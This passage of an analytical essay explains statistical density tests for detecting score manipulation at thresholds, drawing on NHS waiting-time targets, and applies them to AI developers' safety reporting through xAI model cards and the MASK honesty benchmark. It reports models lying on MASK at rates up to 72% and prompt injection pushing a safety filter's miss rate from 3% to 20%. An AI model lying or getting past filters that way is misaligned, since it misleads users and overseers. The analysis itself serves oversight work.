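This bandwidth is good for estimating the density but too wide for testing whether it jumps. Substituting the formula into the two error terms shows that, with p = 2, the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, so the bias is half a standard error. If the same holds for the difference between the two sides, then when there is no jump, T is centred on 0.5 or −0.5 instead of zero. A test that should reject 5% of the time would then reject about 8%. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore choose the bandwidth for a quadratic but calculate T from a cubic fitted in the same window. The cubic follows the curvature that caused most of the bias.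 Its slope is less precise, which the standard error in the formula allows for.

Their example is Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties to write applications for funds, which put the threshold at 59.1984 on a poverty index. There were 2,504 counties below the threshold and 300 at or above it. Cattaneo and colleagues ran six versions of their test, along with McCrary's:

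| Version | Order for bandwidth, for test | Bandwidth below, above | Counties used below, above | T | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bandwidths | 1, 2 | 15.771, 2.326 | 581, 65 | 0.024 | 0.981 |
| Separate bandwidths | 2, 3 | 19.776, 8.296 | 762, 210 | −1.146 | 0.252 |
| Separate bandwidths | 3, 4 | 32.487, 10.808 | 1,598, 232 | −1.083 | 0.279 |
| Common bandwidth | 1, 2 | 3.274 | 99, 95 | −1.355 | 0.175 |
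| Common bandwidth | 2, 3 | 9.213 | 316, 221 | −0.515 | 0.607 |
| Common bandwidth | 3, 4 | 12.270 | 419, 243 | −0.712 | 0.477 |
| McCrary | – | 13.950 | 24, 24 (bins) | 0.142 | 0.887 |

The recommended version with separate bandwidths gives T = −1.146 and p = 0.252. The minus sign means that the estimated density was lower above the threshold than below it, the opposite of what we would expect if counties had tried to qualify. None of the seven versions of the test shows a significant jump. This fits the history, because federal officials built the index from the 1960 census, and no county could have known then that its answers would affect whether it qualified.

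Cattaneo and colleagues argue that binning can greatly reduce a test's power, and note that McCrary's version used only 24 bins on each side of the threshold. The bin count overstates the loss, since each bin can summarise many counties. McCrary's bandwidth was wider than the 12.270 in the row above, so his bins must have covered at least 419 counties below the threshold and 243 above. McCrary cites older work concluding that binning loses information in theory but does little harm in practice.

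Cattaneo and colleagues distribute their test in a free software package called rddensity. Version 3.0 for the R programming language came out on 21 May 2026. Its manual, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2026), *Manipulation Testing Based on Density Discontinuity*, lists the same options and defaults for the test and the bandwidth as the version 2.6 manual, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2024), *Manipulation Testing Based on Density Discontinuity*. The licence and the maintainer have changed. The code may have changed too, and R Observatory's *rddensity* record lists no release notes for 3.0, so anyone who reruns an old analysis should note the version. The features most relevant to AI scores, an adjustment for repeated values and an exact binomial test, date from an upgrade in summer 2020, according to rdpackages' *rddensity* page.

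### What has to be true

Both tests treat the observations as independent draws. Suppose that 12 scores come from three families of four closely related models, and that models in the same family always land on the same side of the threshold. The 12 scores then amount to three coin tosses, so all 12 will land above the threshold by luck one time in eight, compared with one time in 4,096 if the scores were independent.

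The tests also require a continuous running variable, one that can take any value near the threshold. Evaluation scores often can't, because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

The test requires the density to be smooth at the threshold when there is no manipulation. McCrary's formula for the standard error assumes that the density has three continuous derivatives everywhere except at the threshold. In a finite sample, a density that climbs very steeply over one or two percentage points may look like a jump. Placebo tests at nearby values can give some warning of this.

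The analyst needs to choose the threshold before looking at the data. Someone who picks the largest step in a histogram and tests it will find significant jumps far too often. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. A developer can cause the same problem by setting a threshold after seeing the results. If its models score 90.2%, 90.4% and 91% and it then announces a minimum of 90%, all three scores lie just above the threshold even though nobody altered them. The Head Start threshold also came from the data, since it was the index value of the 300th poorest county, but one county out of 2,804 makes little difference.

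Finally, the test works only if manipulation goes mostly in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides which students attend summer school. They fail some students who would have just passed but would benefit from going, and pass an equal number who would have just failed but would be harmed by it. The counts on the two sides don't change, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation. De Lazzer, in *Non-monotonic Selection Issues in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, warns that common specification tests can struggle when similar numbers move each way. On a test of hacking skill, one company may want a score below the threshold to avoid safeguards while another wants a score above it to impress customers, and pooling their results could hide manipulation by both.

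Like the bunching estimator, a density test can't detect shaping that raises every score by the same amount. Suppose all developers switch to a lenient grader that adds two points. If the density at score r was f(r), it is now f(r − 2), which is the same curve moved two points to the right. If the old curve had no jump, the new one doesn't either. In the earlier example with 30 developers in every one-point interval, 60 would cross the 90% threshold, as many as when everyone within two points of it exaggerated, but each interval around the threshold would still contain 30.

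The shift doesn't have to be perfectly uniform. McCrary calls manipulation partial when people influence the running variable but chance also affects where it lands. This usually leaves the density continuous. The developer whose model has a true refusal rate of 89% has a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on any run. If it always runs the test five times and publishes the best result, its score is biased upwards, but the score's density has no jump at 90%. If it stops at the first pass, and publishes the fifth run when all five fail, the density just above 90% is about seven times the density just below. Across many such developers, a density test could detect stopping at the first pass, but not publishing the best of five runs.

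### Rounded scores

On a 200-question test, scores move in steps of half a percentage point. If the pass mark is 90%, the highest possible failing score is 89.5%, however many models take the test, so any smoothing method has to estimate across the gap between the two. In a large sample, the standard error becomes so small that a slight error in that estimate may look like a significant jump.

The default settings of rddensity call for at least 23 different values in each local neighbourhood. A 200-question test has only 21 possible scores from 90% to 100%. Software can still print a T statistic and a p-value for such data, but the theory behind them assumes a continuous variable.

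*Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* (Frandsen, 2017) introduces a test for discrete variables. It works because the number of observations exactly at the threshold has a known distribution if the probabilities of neighbouring values change smoothly. The simplest case uses three neighbouring values. If their expected counts lie on a straight line, the middle one should contain a third of the total. Suppose 5 models score 89%, 17 score 90% and 8 score 91%, all rounded to whole numbers. About 10 of the 30 should be at 90%, and the chance of 17 or more is 0.007. If the analyst allows the line to bend a little, the expected share becomes a range around one third and the evidence is weaker.

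A comparison of three neighbouring values can also miss shaping. If 15 models would have scored at each of 89%, 90% and 91%, but 10 of those at 89% overshoot to 91%, the counts become 5, 15 and 25, and the middle value still has exactly a third of the total. The essay marks in the New York English exams showed that such overshooting can happen.

Frandsen applied his test to workers' votes on whether to unionise. He found signs that close elections were manipulated in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees these elections, and in favour of unions at other times. An analyst who combined the two periods might have found much weaker signs, because the opposing biases would have partly cancelled out.

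### A handful of scores

The exact binomial test, the coin-toss calculation used for the first histogram, is valid even for small samples. Its two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction. With five scores, even a split with all five above the threshold gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With eight scores, a split of 8 to 0 gives 0.008, but 7 to 1 gives 0.070.

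The last column below shows the power of the test if shaping has raised the chance of landing above the threshold from a half to three quarters:

| Scores near the threshold | Fewest above it for p < 0.05 | p-value of that result | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 18% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 10% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 62% |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 94% |

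Eight scores give less power than six because both require a unanimous result, and eight passes in a row are less likely than six. An analyst who decides before seeing the data to look only for too many passes can use a one-sided test, which halves these p-values. Choosing the direction afterwards would be cheating. The p-value of 0.019 for 10 passes out of 12 in the first histogram was one-sided. On the same test, five passes out of five give 0.031.

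Equal chances of falling on either side of the threshold are a reasonable null hypothesis when the density of scores would be nearly flat across the window without the threshold. Suppose that, without a threshold at 90%, the four one-point intervals from 88 to 92% would contain 4, 6, 8 and 10 scores. In a window of two points on each side, 18 of the 28 scores, or 64%, would be above 90% with no shaping. The chance of eight out of eight scores being above 90% would then be 2.9%, compared with 0.4% under equal chances. Narrowing the window to one point on each side lowers the expected share to 57%, but it also halves the number of scores. The analyst can set a different null probability in rddensity, but must justify it with other evidence, such as scores on the same test from before the threshold existed.

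Rounding can also make the odds uneven. If scores are whole percentages, a window "within one point of 90" contains one score below the threshold (89) and two at or above it (90 and 91). With a flat density, two thirds of the scores would be at or above the threshold. Comparing 88 and 89 with 90 and 91 removes this error.

If developers release, and write system cards for, only the models that pass, equal chances of scoring above or below the threshold are the wrong null hypothesis for testing honesty. All eight published scores would be above the threshold, giving a p-value of 0.008. The test would correctly detect that failing scores are missing, but readers could already have learned that from the release rule.

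### When a test finds no jump

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no jump, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. If four of eight scores land above the threshold and four below, a 90% confidence interval for the long-run share above it runs from 19% to 81%. A share of 81% would mean more than four scores above the threshold for each one below, so a developer could not reasonably cite this result as evidence of honest reporting.

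The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that there is a jump of at least a certain size, and the data have to rule it out. The political scientist Erin Hartman and the economist Jack Fitzgerald have each adapted these tests to densities at a threshold. The analyst first chooses a margin, for instance that the density on one side is no more than 1.5 times the density on the other. In McCrary's notation, this means θ must lie between −0.405 and 0.405, since ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The analyst then tests against each limit at the 5% level and concludes that any jump is small only if both tests reject. Equivalently, the analyst can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for θ lies inside the margin.

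McCrary's data on popular elections pass this test. With θ̂ = −0.060 and a standard error of 0.108, the 90% interval is −0.060 ± 1.645 × 0.108, or −0.238 to 0.118. This corresponds to a density just above the threshold between 0.79 and 1.13 times the density just below. The data would fail a stricter test with a margin of 1.1, even though the ordinary test did not detect a jump.

Choosing the margin means judging how much shaping is tolerable, so a regulator or auditor should set it before seeing the scores. A developer that chose its own margin afterwards could make it wide enough to pass. Even a test with a strict margin would miss the lenient grader that gives everyone two extra points, because the density has no jump.

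The three commands in rddensity 3.0 that Cattaneo and colleagues list cover the ordinary test, the bandwidth and the plots, so an analyst would have to add the equivalence test separately. That test is easy to calculate but needs a lot of data. Suppose the density is 0.09 per percentage point on both sides of the threshold, the bandwidth is 3 points, and the estimated jump is exactly zero. With 100 scores, McCrary's formula gives a 90% interval that still allows one side to be more than 2.6 times as dense as the other. Ruling out a ratio of 1.5 would take almost 600 scores.

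## What the tests found in English hospital waiting-time records

English hospitals publish enough data for samples of that size. The National Health Service (NHS) collects waiting times every month from each trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, and compares them with fixed national targets. Researchers who applied density tests to these records found large jumps at some targets and only scattered signs of jumps at others. It was harder to find out whether the hospitals with these jumps had treated patients differently or only recorded them differently.

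### The 18-week standard

Since 2012, the standard has been that at least 92% of the patients on a trust's waiting list should have been waiting for less than 18 weeks. Each trust counts its list at the end of the month. In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) ran Cattaneo and co-authors' test at the 92% threshold on records from January 2016 to September 2021. The records covered between 128 and 139 non-specialist acute trusts a year.

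A trust that narrowly misses this target needs only a small change to meet it. Suppose its list has 1,000 patients and 910 of them, or 91%, have waited less than 18 weeks. Treating 11 of the 90 long waiters leaves 910 of 989 patients under the limit, or 92.01%. The figure is the same if staff instead remove 11 long waiters from the list by wrongly recording that they no longer want treatment. A developer could similarly drop awkward requests from a safety test.

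These are the results for all patients, with the median share who had waited less than 18 weeks:

| Financial year | Median share | Bandwidth below, above | T | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 (3 months) | 92% | 1.59, 1.42 | 6.32 | < 0.001 |
| 2016/17 | 92% | 1.34, 1.34 | 9.22 | < 0.001 |
| 2017/18 | 91% | 1.35, 1.22 | 9.53 | < 0.001 |
| 2018/19 | 89% | 1.60, 1.55 | 8.66 | < 0.001 |
| 2019/20 | 85% | 1.31, 1.28 | 6.77 | < 0.001 |
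| 2020/21 | 64% | 7.13, 7.13 | 1.86 | 0.063 |
| 2021/22 (6 months) | 70% | 7.68, 7.68 | 1.70 | 0.090 |

In the first five years, the histograms are fairly level below the target, dip as they approach it, spike at 92% and then fall quickly. The model of the reporter's choice predicts this spike and gap.

The T values probably overstate the evidence, because the observations are not independent. The methods section describes averaging the monthly figures, but in the captions each observation is one trust in one month, so the same trust can appear 12 times in a year. In the worst case, all 12 of a trust's results are identical. The standard errors should then be √12, or about 3.5, times as large, and the T values for the four full years before the pandemic fall to between 1.95 and 2.75. The results for the first three years would still be significant at the 5% level, while the 2019/20 result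 would fall just short of it. The real dependence must be weaker, since trusts' results change from month to month, so repeated counting is very unlikely to explain the jump.

Money doesn't seem to have been the only motive. Trusts that missed the target could at first lose up to 2.5% of their healthcare income. The NHS formally dropped these fines in 2017/18, but T rose from 9.22 the year before to 9.53 that year. T depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the jump, though, and Quinn and colleagues see slightly smaller spikes in the later histograms. They speculate that trusts still wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers. Regulators also kept pressing trusts that missed the target.

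The target gives hospitals some incentive to treat people who have already waited more than 18 weeks, although Quinn and colleagues think it gives none. In the invented example, treating 11 of these patients brings the trust to 92%, while treating 11 people who had only just joined the list would lower its score to 90.9%. The target gives hospitals no incentive to treat patients with short waits, or to make any further effort once they have met it.

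The study also tested 13 specialties separately. In 2016/17, nine had a p-value below 0.05, compared with three to five in each of the next three years. Across all seven years, 31 of the 87 tests were significant, while about four would be expected if there were no jumps. The weaker results for single specialties make sense, because a trust can reach 92% overall with some specialties above the target and others below it.

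### Did the jump disappear in the pandemic?

Quinn and colleagues write that the threshold effect disappeared in 2020/21 and 2021/22, when hospitals had cut back planned treatment and almost no trusts could reach the target. The test results don't establish that the effect disappeared, because the test may have had too little power to detect it.

There was very little data near the 92% target. In 2020/21, three quarters of the results were at or below 71%. To find enough observations, the software widened the bandwidth from about 1.3 percentage points to 7.1, so the test compared results between about 85% and the target with results between the target and 99%. A curve fitted over seven percentage points would flatten spikes as narrow as the earlier ones, even if trusts close to the target were behaving just as they had before.

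Both T values are also positive, as the researchers had predicted, so a one-sided test would have been reasonable. It would have given p-values of about 0.03 and 0.045, both significant. The repeated counting of trusts weakens this evidence too, and in the worst case would leave almost none of it. Still, the difference between "p < 0.001" and "no evidence" partly reflects the choice of a two-sided test and a fixed cut-off.

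The incentive may have weakened at the same time. Under the model with a squared penalty, a trust at 64% would have to raise its figure by 28 points to reach the target, and the penalty would far exceed the gain. That explains why few trusts got near the target, but it doesn't explain what the trusts at 91% did. Missing the target may also have been less embarrassing when nearly every trust missed it. Showing that the effect had shrunk would require a confidence interval for 2020/21 that excluded jumps as large as the earlier ones.

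### Three cancer standards

A follow-up study by the same lead author, Quinn (2024), *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, gives some indirect evidence on this question. It used the same test on three standards for cancer patients over 13 financial years, from April 2010 to January 2023, with between 151 and 180 trusts a year:

| Standard | Target | Fine per patient, 2013/14 to 2020/21 | Median result in 2010/11 and 2022/23 | Years with p < 0.05 |
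|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist appointment within 2 weeks of an urgent referral | 93% | £200 | 96%, 85% | 3 of 13 |
| First treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | £1,000 | 99%, 95% | 3 of 13 |
| First treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | £1,000 | 88%, 64% | 13 of 13 |

The 62-day standard had a significant jump every year, including the pandemic years, when the NHS had suspended the fines. By 2022/23 the median result had fallen to 64%, the same as for the 18-week standard in 2020/21, and the p-value was still below 0.001. However, the 62-day target was much easier to reach. The top quarter of cancer results started at 73%, 12 points below the target, while the top quarter of 18-week results started 21 points below theirs. The cancer test therefore probably had more data near the threshold. This suggests that trusts close to a target can keep responding to it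 after most others have fallen far behind, which makes it more plausible that some of the 18-week effect survived.

The study's abstract slightly overstates its main result. It reports strong evidence for the 62-day standard in all years, with p < 0.01, but the p-values in the table are 0.014 for 2010/11, 0.010 for 2013/14 and 0.016 for 2021/22. All 13 p-values are below 0.05, so the conclusion still holds at the conventional level.

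If no target had any effect, 39 independent tests at the 5% level would still give about two significant results. A common precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0013 here. Nine of the 13 p-values for the 62-day standard are below 0.001, so those results remain significant. The number of tests matters more for the other two standards, where only the 2-week result for 2018/19 and the 31-day result for 2012/13 might fall below the limit. Both p-values are printed as 0.001, but the unrounded values could be above 0.0013.

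The correction is strict, so the other two standards may still have had an effect. They produced six significant results in 26 tests, when chance alone would give one or two. Quinn also saw a spike at the 2-week target in most years before the pandemic. But the significant years form no obvious pattern. They are 2013/14, 2016/17 and 2018/19 for the 2-week standard, and 2012/13, 2015/16 and 2022/23 for the 31-day standard.

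The test is two-sided, so the p-values don't show the direction of a jump. The 18-week study reported T with its sign, but the cancer study's table has only p-values, so readers have to get the direction from the graphs. The graphs for the 62-day standard clearly show a spike at 85%.

Small patient numbers may account for part of that spike. A trust that treats 20 cancer patients in a month can score 80%, 85% or 90%, but nothing in between. Exactly 85% counts as a pass, so a cluster of such scores would add to the density above the threshold even if trusts ignored the target. Placebo tests at 80% and 90% would help to measure this effect. Clusters caused by small numbers should be even larger there, because 80% is possible whenever the number of patients is a multiple of 5, and 90% whenever it is a multiple of 10, while 85% requires a multiple of 20.

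Quinn offers several explanations for the difference between the standards. The 62-day standard applies to fewer patients than the 2-week standard and carried a larger fine. It covers the whole route from referral to treatment, so a hospital can intervene at several points. Hospitals also performed worse on it to begin with, and its lower target left more room for improvement.

The fine can't be the whole explanation, because the 31-day standard carried the same £1,000 fine. Starting performance seems more promising. Until 2018/19, at least three quarters of the 31-day results were around 97% or higher, above the 96% target, so most trusts had no reason to adjust anything and the test had few observations just below the threshold. The median 62-day result, by contrast, was between 85% and 88% in every year up to 2017/18, so many trusts were close enough to the target for a small change to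 matter. The data can't separate these explanations, and Quinn calls for randomised trials of different target designs.

### A target that moved

Records of flu vaccination among hospital staff give a better check on what trusts would have reported without the target, because the target changed. From 2016/17, the NHS paid trusts for reaching a target vaccination rate, which it set each season at between 70% and 80%. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* found that some trusts reported narrowly achieving the target each year, both when it rose and when it fell.

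The spike moved to each new target the NHS chose, which is strong evidence that the target caused it. If trusts had clustered at 75% because of staff numbers, rounding or the difficulty of persuading the last quarter of their employees, the cluster should have stayed there. A general rise in vaccination might explain why the spike moved up, but not why it moved down when the target was lowered.

The study found no threshold effect at the lower targets that earned trusts only part of the payment. This fits the model of the reporter's choice, in which fewer reporters adjust their figures when the reward is smaller. But a smaller effect is also harder to detect, so trusts may have responded slightly to the partial payments.

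A spike that moves with the target shows that trusts responded to it, but not whether they gave more vaccinations or reported them more fully. The 18-week and cancer studies have a similar limitation because they used totals for each trust and could not follow individual patients.

### Real changes at the four-hour mark

Gruber and colleagues had data on individual patients from 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Under the four-hour rule, a department had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of its patients within four hours of arrival. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient over the limit, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Computer systems warned staff as patients approached the limit.

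Gruber and colleagues used bunching in a 2018 working paper to estimate that the four-hour target shortened waits by 19 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. They raised the estimate to 21 minutes in their 2019 revision and kept that figure in the version published in 2023. In the 2019 version, they also estimated that patients whose waits the target cut from over four hours to under four waited 59 minutes less on average.

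Clerks could have produced a spike at four hours by changing the recorded times, so the researchers looked for effects on treatment. Simply comparing patients on each side of the limit would mislead, because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without the target, hospitals would admit 30% of the patients who leave in the hour before the limit and 50% of those who leave later. If a quarter of the patients now leaving in that hour would have left later without the target, the expected admission rate is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%, even if doctors make the same decisions as before. Only a rate above 35% would suggest a change in treatment.

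After this adjustment, admissions were 4.6 percentage points higher than expected, an increase of 12.2%. Doctors also ordered about 0.1 more tests per patient, such as X-rays and blood tests. The extra admissions did not significantly increase procedures or time in hospital, and Gruber and colleagues think most were placeholders to avoid breaching the limit. Somebody really does decide to admit the patient, but the admission also works like a reclassification because that decision stops the clock. Hospitals received more money for these patients, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

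Most surprisingly, mortality within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14%. By one year, the reduction was 3.1% of the expected rate. The death data came from national records, so emergency department staff could not have produced the result by adjusting their own timestamps.

This estimate assumes that the patients moved across the limit would otherwise have fared like those who stayed beyond it. If doctors had moved the healthier ones, mortality before four hours would have looked too low. Gruber and colleagues checked this by comparing characteristics that treatment can't change. The groups matched on age, arrival by ambulance and predicted mortality, but not on sex or previous illness. The patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories, which should make the estimated fall in mortality too small, if anything. That is reassuring, although doctors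 may know things about a patient that these records leave out.

The researchers also tried to work out whether faster care or extra admissions had saved lives. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe ones had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. On days when the wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions, but its effect on mortality was about the same. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits helped reduce mortality. Severe diagnoses differ from milder ones in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that care changed.

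### Changed care or changed records

Several findings suggest that altered records can't explain most of the four-hour spike. The most direct evidence is the extra admissions and tests, which changing a recorded time would not produce. Gruber and colleagues also found that when more patients were close to four hours, waits grew disproportionately for new arrivals whom they would have expected to stay between three and four hours, but not for those with shorter expected waits. Doctors seem to have turned from some patients to others who were about to breach the limit, since editing records alone would not have made new arrivals wait longer.

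Their other two checks are less convincing. They examined the last digit of every waiting time in minutes, since digits from 0 to 9 should be equally common if nobody tampers with the data, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of records. This check can catch people who type in a favourite number such as 235, but not someone who subtracts exactly ten minutes from each late record, because 247 becomes 237 and the last digit stays the same. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and argue that those hospitals would have altered more records if others were passing that way. This makes it unlikely that hospitals could alter as many records as they liked, but some of those that narrowly missed may have been honest while others cheated to pass.

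English ambulance services had a target to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that government inspectors found evidence in about a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In uncorrected records, the number of responses declined fairly smoothly as response times increased. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, apparently because staff had reclassified responses that took slightly longer.

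On a histogram, the spike in ambulance response times looks much like the one in emergency departments, but ambulance crews had less control over the real times. A doctor can see that a patient has been waiting for three hours and 50 minutes and make a decision before the four-hour limit. An ambulance crew can drive faster, but distance and traffic largely determine when it arrives, so it would struggle to turn many nine-minute journeys into journeys of just under eight. A very sharp spike is therefore more suspicious for ambulances. This is only a rough guide, since a service can also shorten journeys by stationing its vehicles closer to where emergencies tend to occur.

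Real improvement and altered records can also occur together. England used published star ratings to shame ambulance services that missed the target, while the other UK countries did not. England met the target, and the others missed it by wide margins. Faster ambulances and "corrected" times may each explain some of that difference, but the published percentages can't show how much.

The medical journal article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* calls waiting times "dials". It uses "tin openers" for a larger group of imperfect measures, such as mortality, that are liable to raise false alarms and miss real problems. A waiting time with a spike at its target should probably count as a tin opener, since somebody has to check the underlying records before trusting it. For the 18-week standard, an investigator could take the long waiters who left a trust's list just before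 the end of a month and check how many have a matching treatment record, and how many left only because staff had recorded that they no longer needed or wanted treatment.

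## How developers' reports differ from hospital records

The density test found the jump at the 18-week target in records from more than 120 hospital trusts, which all reported the same percentage measure every month against a target they had not set. AI developers publish far fewer numbers, choose most of their own tests, and usually set any limits on the results themselves. A preliminary literature search found no published density or bunching test of AI developers' data, and such a test would be hard to run at present.

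### Who reports, and when

Quinn and colleagues used data from 144 trusts in total, though mergers and missing submissions left fewer in any one year. METR lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. If each published one comparable score a year, there would be twelve observations a year, as many as from a single trust. The standard error formulas in density tests assume a large sample, so twelve scores would be far too few.

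Trusts also report at the end of every month, whether or not the month went well. Developers usually report when they release a model, so the intervals vary. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days later, while more than four months separate xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Irregular dates are a problem if they depend on the results. For example, a developer can postpone a release until a score improves, and the failing score may then never enter the data.

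Hospital records have gaps too. Trusts compile their own figures. Quinn and colleagues left out everything before 2016 because the format was different, and they had to leave out any month in which a trust submitted nothing. If trusts tended to skip bad months, the missing figures would bias the test in the same way as withheld safety scores. But anyone with a list of trusts can at least count the missing submissions.

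Nobody has such a list for AI developers. In its December 2025 framework, xAI said only that it "may publish" its benchmark results and might redact some information. For example, the model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast give a score for political bias, but those for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 don't. Companies can have good reasons to drop a test, but readers have to compare the cards to notice that it's missing.

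European and Californian laws require developers to disclose the safety risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). This leaves developers much more choice over what they report than a duty to report one particular percentage every month would.

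### Whether the numbers measure the same thing

Under the 18-week standard, a patient's wait begins at referral and ends when treatment starts, when a clinician decides no treatment is needed, or when the patient declines it. These rules apply to every trust, but they leave room for judgement. "Treatment" includes giving advice or agreeing to monitor a condition, so a trust could end some waits without doing much.

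The rules for AI tests vary far more than those for hospital records. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on both the model and how testers try to elicit harm, score the answers, define the threat and sample. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate while the model stays the same.

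xAI's refusal test is a good example. The company built thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of them. When it tested Grok 4.1, it discovered that its earlier results had covered only the English requests. The corrected test gave answer rates of 7% for Grok 4.1 with step-by-step reasoning and 5% without it, and xAI warned that readers should not compare these directly with the older figures. Anyone who had missed the warning could have concluded that the new model was less safe. NHS England revises its waiting-time figures too, usually every six months, but under a published policy that covers every trust.

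Five xAI cards from August 2025 to April 2026 report results on the honesty benchmark MASK. xAI tested Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest and Grok 4.20 on a modified version of the benchmark. The other three models may have been tested under conditions similar to each other, but xAI doesn't describe them in enough detail to confirm this. So even within one company, at most three of the five cards report MASK results under the same conditions. A count across companies would require an equally close reading of every developer's methods.

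Chae and colleagues used a cruder method on a much larger group, the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all of them had a model card, the equivalent of a system card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. The researchers searched for keywords, and a card can mention security without giving any test results, so the share with usable scores is probably much lower. They found that the amount of safety documentation depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity, and they describe the disclosures as "noncomparable signals". Their sample includes many small models, so it doesn't show how well the largest developers document their systems.

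A density test can still be valid when definitions are inconsistent. If half of the scores come from an easy version of a benchmark and half from a hard one, and neither distribution has a jump at the threshold, the combined distribution won't have one either. A problem arises when developers choose the version after seeing the result. Inconsistency also reduces the test's power, because mixing in scores from another version makes a jump in one version's scores harder to see.

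### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A density test needs a running variable and a numerical threshold. Most developers' safety frameworks don't use numerical thresholds. OpenAI's levels (High and Critical) and Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) describe what a model could enable people to do, and staff judge from many pieces of evidence whether a model has reached them. There is no single score to plot in a histogram, so an outsider can't see whether models tend to fall just short of a level.

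xAI was an exception for a time. xAI (2025) made two numerical limits part of its conditions for deployment in August 2025. Besides the 1-in-20 limit for restricted biology and chemistry questions, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. Both limits were still in the version of December 2025. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has neither, and doesn't mention MASK. Under that framework, xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable partly through an "overall judgment", which takes into account how reliable the evaluation methods were.

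There are good reasons to prefer judgement to a fixed limit. A fixed limit gives staff a number to aim at, and it can seem more precise than it is if scores depend heavily on the test setup. Judgement lets staff discount a good score from a poor test, but it also lets them discount a bad score, and outsiders can't use a statistical test to find out how often that happens.

A developer that sets its own threshold may already know its model's score when it does so. The August 2025 framework, which sets a 50% limit, has the same date as the Grok 4 card, which reports a score of 43%. Both documents are marked "last updated", so either could have had an earlier version, and the dates don't show which number came first. NHS England could also change its targets, but no trust could set a limit to suit its own results.

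It can also be unclear which result a limit applies to. In the Grok 4 card, xAI reported no answer rate for the restricted biology and chemistry questions, so readers could not check that model against the 1-in-20 (5%) limit. The Grok 4.1 card later gave figures for a filter that screens questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and 0% of restricted chemistry questions. Those rates rose to 20% and 12% when an attacker used prompt injection, which means adding text meant to get a question past the filter. Only the rates without prompt injection are below 5%. These figures don't show whether xAI met the limit, because the framework mentions prompt injection but doesn't specify whether the limit applies under attack, and the model could still refuse questions that the filter let through.

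### Nine scores and one limit

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then find out what it believes in a separate, neutral conversation, and compare its statements with its beliefs. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them.

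Under this definition, the dishonesty rate can fall without the model becoming more honest. If a model has consistent beliefs on 80% of the questions and lies on 60% of those, its dishonesty rate is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. If a new version has consistent beliefs on 70% of the questions and still lies on 60% of those, the rate falls to 42%.

The table includes two extra results from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), in which the company tried adding an instruction to be truthful:

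| Model and setup | Date of card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, told to be honest | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning, told to be truthful | 19 September 2025 | 21% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, told to be truthful | 19 September 2025 | 54% |
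| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, modified MASK | 7 April 2026 | 27% |

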